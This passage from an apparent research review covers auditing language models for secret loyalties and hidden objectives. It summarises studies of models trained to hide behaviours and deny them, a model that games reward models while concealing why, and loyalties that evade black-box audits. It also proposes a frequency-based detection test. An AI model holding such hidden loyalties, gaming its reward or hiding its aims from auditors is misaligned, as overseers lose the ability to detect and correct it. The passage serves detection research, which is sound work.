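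A rare name could still be hard to recognize in the results, because these lists contain single tokens and the tokenizer may split the name into several. One of the models had trained on documents mentioning two invented entities, CodeGuard and TechGuard. When the researchers grouped the tokens that rose together, "guard" was among the top ten in one group. So a name that was new to the model can show up in the results, but an auditor may see only part of it. Altering the hidden states, as Minder and colleagues did, produces whole passages and might produce the full name, though they did not test this.

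*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models without needing the principal's name. A crosscoder is like an SAE trained on both models at once, and some of its features belong to only one of them. The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Both subjects are extremely common in training text. Like an SAE, a crosscoder has a limited dictionary, so it would probably lack a feature for an obscure firm.

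### Audits without a suspect

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models for testing auditing tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors and was trained not to confess it. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Russia is the only state or organization among the hidden loyalties, and it is well known. An investigating agent makes ten guesses about each model's hidden behavior without being told what to look for, and it succeeds if any guess is right.

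The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing.

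Text-only tools also did best in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Making a model continue an answer that began "My secret is" revealed more than SAEs did. The internal methods still helped, even though the researchers had added ten times as much unrelated data to two of their three kinds of model to avoid an unrealistically clear signal. But their auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, such as a single word or the user's gender.

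Another approach trains a model to report what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known behavior. They then trained one set of add-on parameters that makes any of these versions describe its own behavior. An auditor can attach these parameters to a new version of the same model and ask what that version has learned.

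With this add-on, the agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0%, which would make the lead very small. On the copy of Anthropic's model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 false beliefs but never the aim that connected them, which was to score well with the reward model. With a loyal model, the add-on might similarly reveal that the model recommends certain bids but not whom this serves.

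Such add-ons can fail on models fine-tuned differently from those they were trained on, which matters in an audit because the auditor doesn't know what settings an attacker used. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that the basic method soon memorizes its training models. They created extra training examples by averaging the parameters of pairs of fine-tuned models, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

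### What access to the training data adds

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the exercise for which Anthropic built the model with 52 false beliefs. The beliefs were about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic taught Claude 3.5 Haiku the beliefs and trained it to act on 47 of them and not to admit why. The model also acted on beliefs it had not been trained to act on, which is evidence that it had a general aim of getting high scores.

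Four teams investigated without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model. Three found the objective, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the reward models' supposed errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features it activated. One feature led to the crucial documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well.

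SAEs did help when the search started from a strange answer. A model wrote an omelette recipe that included chocolate, and a text search for it returned only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

It's hard to say how much of this would carry over to a loyalty. The objective concerned reward models, not a person or firm, and an SAE is much more likely to have features for AI training than for a regional construction company. The key documents also discussed the model's faults openly, so a search for concerning AI behavior could find them, but it might miss documents that simply praised a company. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

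Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested screening the training data of models loyal to one politician. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data promoted the loyalty, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those promoted it. At 3.125%, three got the highest rating, and one of those promoted it. A random sample of 100 should contain about 12 or 13 such conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the highest rating caught roughly two-fifths of them in the first and a third in the second. These conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, which are much more conspicuous than mild favoritism toward a company would be.

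Counting names in fine-tuning data might work better for an obscure principal than for a famous one, though none of these studies tried it. A firm with 100 mentions in 5 trillion tokens should appear 0.002 times in 100 million tokens of fine-tuning data, so 50 mentions would stand out. The most mentioned country in Chan and colleagues' sample would appear about 16,600 times, so nobody would notice 50 more. This search would produce many false alarms, because developers also train on synthetic text full of invented names like TechGuard.

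### Calibrating a search by frequency

Auditors will still need searches that start from a name, if only to check names that the other methods suggest. Lamerton and Roger found that questioning never revealed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know the politician, even if the auditor knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. When the auditor knew the name, questioning revealed the loyalty in about 5% of responses on average, and 17% in the best case.

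Such tests also need controls. In one test where the auditor knew both the name and the circumstances, the smallest loyal model appeared loyal in 40% of conversations, while the same model without the loyalty appeared loyal in 70%. Replacing the politician's name was more informative. In direct tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, the real principal's name produced loyal responses 18% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for the names of four other politicians.

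None of these audits reports detection rates by how often the principal's name appears in training text. The name swaps come closest, but they involve only one principal and don't match the politicians by frequency. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls for "principal-specific evaluation suites", which could include such a comparison. The untested design below follows from the evidence on rare entities.

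Researchers would choose principals that differ in how often the pretraining data mentions them, for instance over a million times, around 10,000, around 100, and never. For each principal, they would train a loyal model and a matched control on the same examples with only the name changed. They would then check that the loyalties affect behavior equally strongly in every group. Otherwise, a low detection rate for rare names might only mean that the model had not learned the loyalty.

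The search would score the principal's name and a set of control names of the same type and similar frequency. If $k$ of $m$ controls score at least as high as the principal, the chance of a rank that high without any loyalty is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{m + 1}$$

With 99 controls, the lowest possible value is 1%. Little-known names are easier to test than famous ones in this respect, because it is easy to find 99 construction companies as obscure as the suspect, but there aren't 99 countries mentioned as often as France.

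The researchers would run each test with the name alone and again with a page about the entity in the input. If the search finds a rare principal only when the page is present, it can detect the loyalty, but the model recalls too little from the name alone. If the search misses the principal both times, the auditor needs a different search.

Finally, they would report a detection rate for each group. Ten loyal models per group would probably be enough to tell a 90% detection rate from a 30% one, but telling 90% from 70% would take about 60 per group. Four groups of 60 would require 240 loyal models and as many controls. That is a lot of training, but Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned about 600 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, and Boëlle and colleagues worked with 4,760 versions of a smaller one.

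### Names that are stronger than expected

Rarity might also help an auditor directly. If a model represents a little-known firm much more strongly than the firm's public frequency predicts, someone may have trained the model on extra text about it. To look for such firms, an auditor could measure the strength $s_i$ of many names, count their mentions $n_i$ in a public corpus, fit a line, and see how far each name lies above it:

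$$r_i = s_i - (a + b \log_{10} n_i)$$

The names with the largest $r_i$ would be examined more closely. None of the studies above tried this on a tampered model, and such predictions have large errors. When Merullo and colleagues estimated frequencies from linear maps, about 30% of their estimates for OLMo-7B were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

If errors of this size follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 900 of 10,000 names in an untampered model would look at least 20 times as frequent as they are, and about 190 would look at least 100 times as frequent. Planting a claim as Slocum and colleagues did could multiply the count of a firm with 100 mentions by similar factors. So a tampered firm might be near the top of the list, but hundreds of names that were not tampered with could be there too.

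Many of those names would have ordinary explanations. The developer may have licensed text that no public corpus contains, or the firm's name may consist of familiar words. The firm may also be associated with something famous, or have a few varied descriptions on well-regarded sites. The formula gives no prediction for firms that never appear in the public corpus.

The test could also miss a real loyalty, because a model that has learned to favor a firm may still represent everything else about that firm as weakly as before.

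The test would be more useful if the auditor also had an earlier version of the model. They could measure each name in both versions and look for the largest increases. Licensed text, familiar words and famous associations from pretraining would affect both about equally, so their effects would mostly cancel out.
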